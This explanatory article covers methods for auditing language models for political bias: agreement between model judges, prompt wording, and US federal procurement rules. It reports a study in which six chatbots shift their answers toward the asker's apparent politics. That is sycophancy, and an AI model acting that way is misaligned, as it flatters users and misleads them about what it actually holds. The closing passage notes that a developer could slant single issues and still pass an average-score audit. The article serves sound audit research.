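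Because Claude was grading Claude, Anthropic repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders agreed on 92% of the pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The grades therefore do not depend much on which company's model assigns them. The higher agreement is not evidence that the models are better judges than people, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

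As a precaution, Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, used three judges from Chinese, European and American developers that had not made either of the chatbots under test. The judges placed each answer between two named positions on its topic, and the majority decided the label. They agreed closely overall (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.82 or 0.91, depending on how the prompts were written). Agreement was lowest on the war between Russia and Ukraine. Human coding of a random sample would show whether the majority was right and could also supply the correction described above.

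### How the asker and the prompt change the answers

Even a perfect judge can only assess the answers it receives. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six chatbots the same multiple-choice questions and varied one introductory sentence. One version began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," and another presented the asker as a progressive Democrat. For the main test, they used 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most and recorded which party's respondents each answer resembled more.

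| Introduction | Share of answers closer to Democrats, range across six chatbots |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the share with no introduction |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Every chatbot was closer to the Democrats by default and closer to the Republicans when a conservative asked. On the main measure, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left.

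Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the chatbots assume by default that the asker wants a left-leaning answer. Asked which option the asker wanted to hear, the chatbots chose the Democratic one 75% of the time with no introduction, 87% when the asker was introduced as a progressive, and 19% when introduced as a conservative. These replies are consistent with the argument but do not establish it, because a chatbot that treats the left-leaning answer as correct might also predict that an unknown person wants to hear it.

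A second piece of evidence is weaker. The chatbots that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right after the conservative introduction (a correlation of 0.80). But if the introduction brought all six to about the same score for any reason, those that started furthest left would move the most. For example, the chatbots might have treated it as a request to answer like a conservative.

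An audit whose prompts don't describe the user measures how a chatbot answers someone it has no information about, and these answers seem fairly stable. Describing the user as a student, a retiree or an ordinary American changed the answers less than a tenth as much as describing the user as a conservative did. But such an audit doesn't show what a conservative user would see, so an audit should report results for several kinds of user.

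Forcing a chatbot to choose an option can also make its answers lean to one side. Tam points out that a chatbot asked to agree or disagree cannot reply that there are good arguments on both sides, as it might in an open conversation. Törnberg and Schimmel classified 36 of the Political Compass Test's 62 statements as right-leaning and 20 as left-leaning. A chatbot that tended to agree with everything would therefore score to the right, but the six chatbots scored to the left.

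Open questions avoid forced choices, but their wording matters just as much. Chalkidis compared two ways of writing audit prompts. One inserts a topic into a fixed template, such as "What is your opinion on X?". In the other, the language model Claude Opus 4.8 writes whole prompts, using real users' prompts as examples. Human readers found the model-written prompts about as realistic as real ones, and more realistic than the templates.

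Templates and Claude were each used to produce supposedly neutral prompts on six topics, for three tasks: giving information, sharing an opinion and helping with writing. The judges placed GPT-5.4 mini's answers on a scale from −2 to 2. Across the 18 combinations of topic and task, the average distance from the midpoint was 0.48 with the templates and 0.07 with Claude's prompts. For information about climate change, the score was −1.63 with the templates and −0.39 with Claude's prompts. Negative scores on this topic indicate support for urgent action.

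The difference came mostly from climate change and the war in Ukraine, where the inserted phrases were not neutral. "The climate change and the appropriate policy response" presupposes that a response is needed, and "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine" identifies Russia as the aggressor. The chatbot may have adopted these premises in its answers. The lower scores don't necessarily reflect its true position either, since Claude's prompts could have their own biases and real users may well ask about "the Russian invasion". But two audits of the same chatbot can produce very different estimates of its lean, even with the same judges and topics.

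An audit's results also depend on the task. When users asked for help writing from a particular side, GPT-5.4 mini usually complied, and its answers were more one-sided than when users asked for information. An audit based on such writing mostly measures whether the model follows instructions.

### What US procurement rules require

The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, issued in July 2025, requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write both principles into contracts and to obtain documentation from vendors.

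Neither document prescribes a test of political lean, a scoring method or a maximum score. The order allows vendors to comply by disclosing material such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations. A vendor can therefore submit results from its own prompts and judge, and an agency has no common standard for comparing them with another vendor's.

An ideology score could not show whether a developer complied with the neutrality principle, because compliance depends partly on what the developer intended. A chatbot might score left because of its pre-training data, its raters' preferences, the auditor's wording or the classifier's errors, even if nobody intended it. A developer could also deliberately slant the answers on a single issue and leave the average score almost unchanged.
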